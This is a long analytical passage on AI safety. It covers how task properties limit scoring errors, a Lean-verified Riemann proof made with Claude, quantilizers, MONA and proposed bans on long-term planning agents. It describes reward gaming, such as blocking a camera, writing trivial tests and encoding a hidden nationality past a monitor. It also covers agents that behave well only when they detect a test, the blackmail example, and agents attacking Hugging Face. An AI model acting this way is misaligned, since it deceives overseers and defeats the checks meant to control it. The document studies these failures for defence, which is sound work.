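Other replies focused on the actions available to a chess program. Its programmers can describe every legal move and the conditions for winning, so it never considers anything else. One commenter imagined giving the same goal to a system that answers in ordinary sentences and looks for the plan most likely to work. This system's possible actions include blackmail, and it tells the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that his opponent knows about an affair and loses on purpose.

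Ngo replied to this kind of example that a highly agentic system would misbehave on almost any task, so its behaviour reveals little about chess. He wanted to know how agentic the *first* system able to do each task would be. He hoped that systems could do groundbreaking science while being much worse at gaining power.

### Five properties of a task

Five properties explain more than difficulty does, because each removes a particular kind of evaluation error.

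| Property | Error it removes | Chess | Computer-checked proof | Starting a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of actions | High scores for plans that do damage outside the task | Yes | Only if the system can do nothing but submit proofs | No |
| Exact prediction of effects | Wrong predictions of what an action will cause | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact test of success | Bias and rare overestimates in scores for finished work | Yes | Yes, for the statement as written | No |
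| Judge outside the system's reach | High scores gained by persuasion or tampering | Yes | Only if the checker runs separately | No |
| Cheap repeated feedback | Much of the noise, and bias that shows up in trials | Yes | Yes | No |

A closed list of actions limits the harm that scoring errors can cause, without making the scores more accurate. A chess program can still overrate a move, but the worst a bad plan can do is lose the game. Someone who founds a company can borrow money, hire people, lobby a government or break the law, and nobody can list all the possibilities in advance.

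A chess program can always compute exactly what position a move will produce. It can't predict with certainty which reply the opponent will choose, but it can list every possible reply, whereas a company that cuts its prices cannot list everything its competitors might do.

When success can be tested exactly, finished work cannot get a high score by mistake. The goal "Found a billion-dollar company" is a less exact test than it looks. One commenter suggested that the easiest way to pass it is to build a modest software firm and then cause hyperinflation. Even in a game, the exact test applies only at the end. KataGo had to estimate the value of unfinished positions, so its weakness survived despite the game's fixed rules.

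In chess, the position on the board determines whether a king is in checkmate, and no argument can change that. Investors, customers and regulators judge a company partly by what it tells them, so a business plan can score higher if it includes misleading them.

A system can get feedback easily when it can try something, see the result and start again. A chess program can do this by returning to an earlier position and trying another move, but a founder who loses the company's money cannot. Barak and Edelman explain in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that this matters for training because, if every step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a distant reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A world model's chance of predicting every step correctly shrinks in much the same way.

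The same goal can have these properties or lack them, depending on how people set up the task. A system that only ranks compounds for laboratory tests has a closed list of actions and a judge it cannot persuade. A system allowed to do anything likely to cure cancer has neither. The answer to Ngo's question about cancer therefore depends on what the system can do and who checks the result.

### Winning only on the board

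*Chess bots do not have goals* gives a different reason why chess programs are safe. A chess program behaves as if it wants to win when choosing among legal moves, but it does not object when an opponent makes an illegal move, bait weak players into mistakes or look for more games to win. Many goals would produce the same play on the board, and only a few of them include winning by other means. Nothing in training favours those few, because any part of the network devoted to the outside world does not help choose moves.

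A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that chess programs are safe, whether or not they have goals, because they have few possible outputs. A move takes a piece from one of 64 squares to another, so there are at most 4,032 pairs of squares. Designers could list every output in advance and check that none is dangerous. The post's author answered that narrow training matters more than the number of outputs. The author would not expect training a language model on chess to give it a desire to win, even though it has an enormous range of outputs.

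The same staff member guessed that the vast majority of theorem provers are basically safe, even under strong optimisation. The number of possible outputs cannot fully explain why they would be safe, because there are infinitely many possible proofs and nobody can inspect them all beforehand. A more plausible reason is that a prover's output has no effect except that a checker accepts or rejects it.

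Narrow training is less reassuring for general agents, which learn to use computers, write programs and look up information across many tasks. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face went far outside their assigned task.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The primary account is his four-page note, which lists 20 steps dated from 6 October to 16 November.

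According to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann*, the starting idea came from a version of the problem for finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements), which mathematicians had already proved. Alpöge chose which directions and analogies to explore, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives an example from the note, in which Claude suggested how long to make a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The reasoning takes up more than 250,000 pages, and he has not yet mastered all the mathematics in it.

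The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used this task as an example of danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts his scenario, in which an AI system told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. After the proof appeared, Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

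Nothing in the published accounts resembles Bostrom's scenario, so Ngo's guess looks right. The argument from the space of plans depends on harmful plans working far better than ordinary ones, and here ordinary mathematical work succeeded in about six weeks. But the proof came from Claude, a general model that also writes software and carries out long tasks on computers, rather than from the kind of system Ngo hoped for.

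An earlier result about the same function shows how independently such a system can work. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, which all failed. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of programs, tested ideas numerically against known zeros of the function and refereed each other's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement. The work produced a new lower bound but not a full proof.

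Although mathematics is isolated from the world, those agents could run commands on a computer, so they had no fixed list of actions and could do much more than mathematics. The absence of harm is therefore evidence about Claude and its working environment as well as about mathematics.

### Why wrong proofs cost so little

Alpöge published his proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step against the rules of logic. Formalising a proof in such a language used to take enormous human effort. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the work for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, at 20 person-years. AI systems can now translate a written proof into Lean. Anthropic used this method on Fermat's last theorem in 2026 and produced 13 million lines in 11 days.

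An exact checker lets a system search widely for a proof without accepting a faulty one. Suppose one attempted proof in 10,000 is correct. A system that submits 10,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of including a correct one, and the checker rejects all the others. More attempts raise that chance, and each failure only uses computing time. A human referee who accepts 1 per cent of faulty proofs, by contrast, would accept about 100 of them for every correct one.

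The proof checker also supplies the repeated feedback that a company founder lacks. Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). For a hard problem, it also generates millions of similar ones and learns from solving them.

### What a proof checker leaves open

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement in the code, but not that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a version of Fermat's last theorem that looks correct: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

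A mistake that makes the theorem false would be noticed, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose somebody wrote that every zero of the Riemann zeta function with real part greater than 1 has real part ½. The function has no such zeros, so the statement is trivially true, and proving it would not help settle the Riemann hypothesis. If a system could write the statement itself and earned a reward for any accepted proof, a search for rewards would favour this kind of error.

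Mismatches between statements and claims already occur, though not necessarily for that reason. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, and 290 theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and notes that OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a similar mismatch between the paper and the code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution.

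Long definitions make a statement harder to check. The company Axiom used AI agents to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for errors in the list of groups, since omitting a group would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. A proof gives less protection against an error that makes the theorem easier, such as a definition of "simple group" that excludes some groups.

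The Riemann proof is much safer in this respect. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Alpöge's code proves that version. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A misstated hypothesis would probably have failed that test.

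People also had to keep the AI system from interfering with the checker. Lean files are programs, and AI-written code could in theory delete Buzzard's files, so he opened the Fermat code in an isolated environment. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independent checkers on an export that contained no executable code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The groups certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

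### Does long-term planning pay in the real world?

Nobody can write a one-line formal statement of what makes a company good. Barak and Edelman argue that starting or running one also differs from chess because better planning helps less in a chaotic world. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but its advantage disappears when the forecast is for far enough ahead. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where many people react to one another.

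In a simple model of chaos, the returns to more accurate measurement diminish quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately extends the useful forecast by 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6 days, so a planner with measurements a thousand times more accurate can forecast about 20 days further.

Barak and Edelman conclude that AI systems will have their greatest advantage in work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. They compare a company run by an AI chief executive with one run by a person who has AI engineers and advisers, and doubt that the first would have much advantage. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this division of labour fairly well, since Alpöge set the direction and others could check the result without trusting the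 strategy behind it.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite Swedish army tests in which chief executives of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, below doctors at 1.2. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the very top of the range. But among executives in the same data, higher scores go with larger companies and higher pay. Executives of the smallest companies scored only 0.4, and those of large companies earned almost three times as much. Differences between people are also weak evidence about a system that can read every document in a company at once.

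A reader of the essay objected that an AI system needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so showing that most elaborate strategies fail is not enough. A commenter in the discussion of Ngo's tasks gives a stronger reply. The commenter agrees that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance. A plan for ten experiments, each with ten possible results, would need instructions for ten billion sequences of results, but a reasoner that waits for each result has to interpret only the ten that occur. Unpredictability therefore makes fixed plans fail but favours a system that keeps observing and replanning.

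A chess program cannot list all its moves before the game, so it searches again after every reply. A system with a goal ten years away can likewise replan as events unfold, so chaos limits how deep it can usefully search but not how distant its goals can be. Money and influence may become more valuable when events are hard to predict, because they help in many different futures.

Replanning also weakens human approval as a safeguard. If a plan is to "run this system and do what it recommends", people who read the plan learn little about what will happen and have to judge the system instead. The commenter thought a cure for cancer might not require such a plan, because a lot of fast trial and error could be enough.

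This reply shows that a long-term goal can survive in a chaotic world, but it does not show that an AI system would pursue one better than people with AI tools, who can replan too. That depends on whether the system's speed and capacity for information matter more than the slow, ambiguous feedback both sides receive. Barak and Edelman's evidence on this point dates from when GPT-3 was a leading language model and reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Reinforcement learning has since produced strong results in mathematics.

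Their preferred alternative, an AI adviser that would justify each decision by a measurable gain such as higher revenue or market share, also has a scoring problem. They give the example of selling a product at a loss to win customers. That may be a good decision, but an adviser that searches for the largest gain in market share could recommend losses that the company never recovers.

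## Proposals to limit how far or how hard a system plans

An AI adviser that searches for the largest gain in market share inherits every flaw in that measure, and nobody knows how to write a flawless measure for open-ended tasks. Some researchers therefore accept that scores will contain errors and try to limit the planning instead. Quantilizers limit how strongly a system favours high scores. MONA, a training method, limits how far ahead a system is rewarded for looking. A third proposal would ban building the most capable long-term planners.

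### Quantilizers: a random pick from the better plans

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer starts from a *trusted distribution*, which gives every action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. The system ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and picks at random from those actions in proportion to their original probabilities. It imitates the distribution when q = 1 and becomes an ordinary maximiser, restricted to actions the distribution contains, as q approaches zero.

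The safety guarantee follows from one property, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions that survive the cut had a total probability of q, so dividing each by q makes them add up to 1. Discarded actions drop to zero. For every action, then,

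Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the trusted distribution)/q.

If one in a million human actions causes serious harm and q = 0.01, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's actions causes serious harm. It reaches that rate only if every harmful action scores in the top 1 per cent. A maximiser has no such limit, because it picks the highest-scoring action however rarely people would take it.

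The earlier example, in which one plan in a thousand scores 6 but has a true value of −10, shows the setting's effect. In this example, the trusted distribution is the pool of plans.

| q | Chance of picking a flawed plan | Expected true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.13 |
| 0.04 | 2.5% | 1.24 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.72 |
| 0.001 | 99% | −9.9 |

Taking the best of N random plans has a similar guarantee, with N in place of 1/q. In this example, the best of ten plans carries the same 1 per cent risk as a quantilizer with q = 0.1 but is worth only 0.98. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best strategy for any limit of this kind. A quantilizer can also draw a million plans to locate the top tenth without selecting more strongly, much as pessimistic selection does for language models.

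### What the trusted distribution has to provide

The bound is the harm rate divided by q, so using it requires knowing that rate. To be 95 per cent sure that people do harm less than once in a million actions, researchers would have to observe about three million actions and find none harmful. If the distribution is a language model, the rate may be far higher. In the long coding tasks described earlier, GPT-5.5 submitted shortcuts in 26 per cent of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 per cent. With q = 0.1, the bound is 5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 260 per cent for GPT-5.5. The bound for GPT-5.5 is uninformative because no rate can exceed 100 per cent.

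*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to choosing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where trusted distributions come from. A uniform distribution over all possible plans would be a poor choice because, if the argument from the space of plans is right, most successful plans seize resources, and a random pick from the top would probably do the same. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizing over a uniform distribution among the decision rules it analyses for this tendency.

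Human behaviour is a better source for a quantilizer's distribution, but it changes over time. Critics object that any system that settles for a good-enough score could reach it by building a maximiser. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would avoid this if delegating to a maximiser is very unlikely under its distribution. That was a reasonable assumption in 2015, but software developers now hand work to AI agents every day, so a distribution based on their behaviour would include delegation to AI agents.

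Carey finds that the guarantee also depends on the score leaving out only a limited amount of benefit, though it may leave out harms. Suppose 1 per cent of human actions have a hidden harm of 100, another 1 per cent have a hidden benefit of 100, and the rest have neither. These effects cancel out on average. But if all the harmful actions score in the top tenth and none of the beneficial ones do, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does an average hidden harm of 10. This loss has no upper limit, because the hidden effects could be larger and still cancel out across human actions. Carey proves that imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee when hidden effects have no limit in either direction.

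Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. In another, a car had to reach a finish line but earned points for being far to the right, so the learner parked on the wrong hill. In the third, a pinball program trapped the ball between two bumpers, which scored well but which Carey counted as unwanted. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than the reinforcement learner on all three tasks.

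Quantilizers had more trouble outperforming plain imitation. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation on the hopping task, where it copied roughly the best 38 of 3,835 demonstrations. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The programs had a limited set of demonstrations to learn from, and keeping only the best ones left them with even fewer.

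### Why repeated use weakens the bound

The bound on a quantilizer's risk of harm applies to a single choice. If each of its actions has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a quantilizer that acts 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of doing harm at least once, compared with 1 per cent for the people it imitates.

A quantilizer that chooses one action at a time gives weaker protection against harm that takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in sequence and people take each one 1 per cent of the time, so they cause the disaster once in a million attempts. If each action scores in the top 1 per cent at its step, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all three every time. Each choice can multiply an action's probability by up to 100, so three choices can multiply the probability of the disaster by up to a million.

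Applying q once, to the whole sequence, restores the original bound of one in 10,000. But the system can then make the entire plan at most 100 times as likely as it would be for a person. Spread evenly over 20 steps, that factor makes the preferred action at each step only 1.26 times as likely, so a long plan chosen this way looks much like what people would have done anyway.

The limit also applies to excellent plans. If one human proposal in a million would lead to a cure for cancer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes that proposal at most once in 10,000 attempts. This matters little for tasks that people already do fairly well, but it removes most of the reason to use the system for tasks at which everyone has failed.

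### MONA: rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a different approach and change what a system learns from. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training makes an action more likely if it leads to a high total of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the immediate reward, the later terms are future rewards and γ is the discount factor. MONA replaces everything after the first term with a judgement:

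r₀ + A.

A is the *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person, a model of a person's judgements or a written rule, but must not base the estimate on what happened afterwards. The agent can still learn long plans, provided the overseer can recognise how each step is useful.

In the researchers' simplest test of MONA, an agent on a small grid must push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. Each box in the hole adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. If the intended solution takes five steps, it earns 0.95. If the agent instead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole, taking 15 steps, it earns 1.85. Ordinary training reinforces the move that blocked the camera because it led to the extra points. MONA gives the agent no incentive to learn that move, because it earns no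 immediate points and no approval.

The other two tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, on tasks with two steps.

| Task | Plan that games the reward | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct but very easy tests | High measured reward, poor results on hidden tests | Lower measured reward, better results on hidden tests |
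| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the summary | More accurate than should be possible without the nationality | About as accurate as possible without it |
| Push one box into a hole | Block the camera and push in two | Learns to block the camera | Pushes in one box |

In the loan task, a second model read every summary and penalised any mention of nationality. The agent trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the penalty, but it learned to describe the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and then used the tone to decide. When the researchers swapped the nationality and kept everything else the same, its accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.

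Both methods received the same rewards, so the difference in results comes from how far back training carried those rewards to earlier steps. This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence of how often the problem arises in practice, because the researchers designed each task so that gaming it took more than one step. They also told the programming model to write incorrect solutions at first, to leave it room to improve.

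### Where MONA stops helping

MONA does not prevent a harmful action that earns a high reward by itself. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent can also earn approval by misleading the overseer about a single step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making steps small enough to judge. This may be difficult for a very capable system, because a single action can have large effects.

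The approval must also stay independent of results, and this is easy to get wrong. In one version of the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The summaries began to hide nationality again, because their tone swayed the fixed copy too. Asking better forecasters could fail in the same way. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the summary without knowing why.

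MONA also limits only what training rewards, so a model that acquired an unwanted aim in some other way can still plan many steps ahead when it runs. An agent may also take the first step of a harmful plan for an innocent reason and then be rewarded for the second, though this is less likely than with training that searches for such plans.

Heath's follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), examines the most practical difficulty, which is where the approval comes from. It uses the camera task, for which the original researchers had released results from neural-network agents. In those results, ordinary training produced camera-blocking 91.5 per cent of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7 per cent of the time. MONA with perfect approval produced camera-blocking 0 per cent of the time and the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath then trained two small networks,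 one to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict camera-blocking, and replaced the perfect approval with the first prediction minus the second.

The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at almost everything would also fail to block the camera. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the failures to too little training. The approval networks also learned from examples of camera-blocking, whereas MONA is attractive mainly because it should work when nobody can recognise the harmful plan. It is still unclear whether a practical overseer can guide an agent through a realistic task.

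### Giving up the plans nobody can foresee

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned the move, because no overseer would have approved it. In Go, this limit would reduce performance without improving safety, because the rules determine the winner exactly. The same is true of mathematical proofs, as long as the system can only submit them to a reliable checker.

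When the score is unreliable, a plan that people can't understand may be brilliant or may only look good. Suppose nine such plans in ten gain 10 points and the tenth loses 100. The plans then lose 1 point each on average, so it is better to refuse them all than to accept them all. If the tenth loses only 20, the plans gain 7 points each on average, and refusing them all gives up that gain. Farquhar and colleagues think today's systems are closer to the second case and do not recommend MONA for them, except where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable.

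The MONA paper proves that an agent maximising the MONA objective does at least as well as an expert from every starting point, if approval equals the reward that the expert would go on to earn after each action. The agent chooses each step on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards, and it can improve on the expert by choosing that step better.

MONA also allows intermediate settings, in which training counts real rewards for a few steps and approval after that. On the camera task, a longer horizon made camera-blocking more likely, but when the approval was noisy, the agent needed some extra horizon to do the task at all. The safe-horizon theorem describes a similar trade-off for errors in a world model, whereas in the camera task the error is in the reward and the agent's predictions may be perfect.

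### A ban on building some long-term planners

Both methods depend on developers choosing to use them. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents* and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The paper defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period.

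The short version of Cohen's argument assumes that a very advanced reinforcement learner will be good at maximising its reward, and that truly maximising reward means removing anything that might interrupt it, including people who could switch the agent off. A longer version adds that the agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, be willing to investigate whether tampering with its reward would increase it, be able to investigate this without giving up much, and have some way to tamper successfully.

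The willingness to tamper is the most doubtful condition. Training a system with rewards does not guarantee that it will pursue the reward itself. Turner's objection to agents that maximise a grader's verdict relies on the same distinction. Cohen notes that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to say why. He expects capable reinforcement learners to behave differently because exploring every source of reward helps them succeed in complicated environments. That is a plausible reason to worry, but it does not show that every capable long-term planner would tamper, and Cohen agrees that some possible ones would be harmless or even wonderful.

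### Why a test cannot settle the matter

The case for a ban rests on the claim that testing could not distinguish harmless agents from dangerous ones. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Berkeley centre CHAI, argues that to learn whether an agent would escape human control, testers must give it a chance to escape. The agent may take that chance if it is real, but an agent that notices the chance is fake has an incentive to behave well, because it must pass the test to be deployed.

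Suppose half of all agents of some type are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones that do not recognise that they are being tested. If none of them recognise it, an agent that passes has a 9 per cent chance of being dangerous. If all of them recognise it and pass, the chance is still 50 per cent, but the testers see the same passing result. Cohen adds that fake opportunities could work for years, and produce results for hundreds of papers, before the first agent that can see through them makes all that evidence irrelevant.

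In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents in an evaluation reached a real company's systems, which illustrates the risk of giving agents real opportunities to cause harm during tests. The attack also shows that evaluations can still reveal dangerous behaviour. A failed test is informative even if a passed one is not, so the dilemma is a reason to distrust reassuring results, but not to stop testing.

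### Deciding which systems count

If tests cannot identify dangerous agents, a law needs another way to identify them. Cohen suggests listing the capabilities that would allow an agent to escape control and estimating the computing power and kind of training needed to produce them. Systems trained with too little computing power to be dangerous would be exempt, as would systems that only imitate people. According to the article's database abstract, Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and controls on production.

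Cohen calls computing power a crude measure and accepts that the law would stop some harmless systems. *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, shows how hard it is to set a threshold. It asked governments to prohibit long-term planning agents until they were proven safe, and separately to treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as high-risk. The think tank wanted to raise that threshold as larger models proved safe and lower it as better algorithms made smaller models more capable.

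Training compute also does not measure search. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, objects that their abilities come largely from computation they do while running. For example, more search makes KataGo far stronger without further training. The paper proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they can carry out autonomously. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) suggest measuring a model's agency from its internal activity and setting hard limits on that agency. This would require a measurement that developers could not easily train their models to evade.

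The exemption for imitators has become harder to apply. In 2024 Cohen described language models as hybrids that were strong because they imitated human text and were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning for long tasks. As a result, many of the most useful systems now belong to the category he wanted to restrict.

### From proposal to law

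No country appears to have enacted the ban. The European Union's AI Act regulates the most powerful general-purpose models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that one of the Act's central duties is to document and report serious incidents. That duty applies after something has gone wrong, whereas Cohen and colleagues want to prevent the system from existing. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, dealt with mass casualties and very costly damage, and Cohen said it was not really about losing control of AI.

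In the United States, a ban would also face legal obstacles. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) describes two ways to restrict dangerous systems. If an agency had to approve each system, the main obstacle would be the limits on how agencies make rules. If the government classified dangerous research, courts might treat this as censorship in advance. The government would then have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, which is difficult when the argument for the ban is that no test can demonstrate the danger.

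Cohen attributes much of the academic resistance to a reluctance to discuss anything speculative, and complains that critics seldom say which premise is wrong. But a ban has large and certain drawbacks, so its supporters need to do more than show that their argument is hard to refute. Cohen thinks a ban may need more careful academic study before any legislature passes it, and suggests export controls and more openness about companies' safety tests in the meantime.

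### Width, horizon and permission

| | Quantilizers | MONA | Limits on long-term planning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they restrict | Width: how strongly the search favours high scores | Horizon: how far ahead training rewards the agent for looking | Development and deployment |
| What people must trust | The distribution of actions | The overseer's foresight | The criteria for which systems count |
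| Harm they leave | Harm that is common in the distribution or builds up over many choices | Harm from a single step that the overseer approves | Harm from exempt or unidentified systems |
| Useful plans they give up | Rare ones | Ones the overseer cannot foresee | All plans from forbidden systems |

Quantilization and MONA each partly reduce a risk that the other handles poorly. A quantilizer that chooses one step at a time is weakest against harmful sequences of steps, but MONA gives an agent no incentive to set these up. MONA does least to prevent a single step that persuades the overseer, and a quantilizer limits that risk when such steps are rare. If one ordinary step in 100,000 is that persuasive, choosing at random from the top 1 per cent by approval keeps the chance of taking one to at most one in 1,000 per step. Nobody has published a test of the combination, and it would give up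 both rare plans and plans the overseer cannot foresee.

Cohen has proposed a stricter limit on the planning horizon, which he calls boxed myopic AI. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the rewards it receives before the door opens. It might understand how its advice would affect the outside world, but those effects would come too late to change its reward. Cohen acknowledges that such a system could not interact quickly with the rest of the economy, and Kraus points out that businesses would normally prefer a system without this constraint.

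That commercial pressure is the main argument for legal limits, since a developer who accepts a weaker planner may lose customers to one who does not. Cohen would relax the ban as researchers learn which designs are safe. If a quantilizer or a MONA agent did useful work on a long, realistic task, regulators would therefore have a design they could permit while still banning others.
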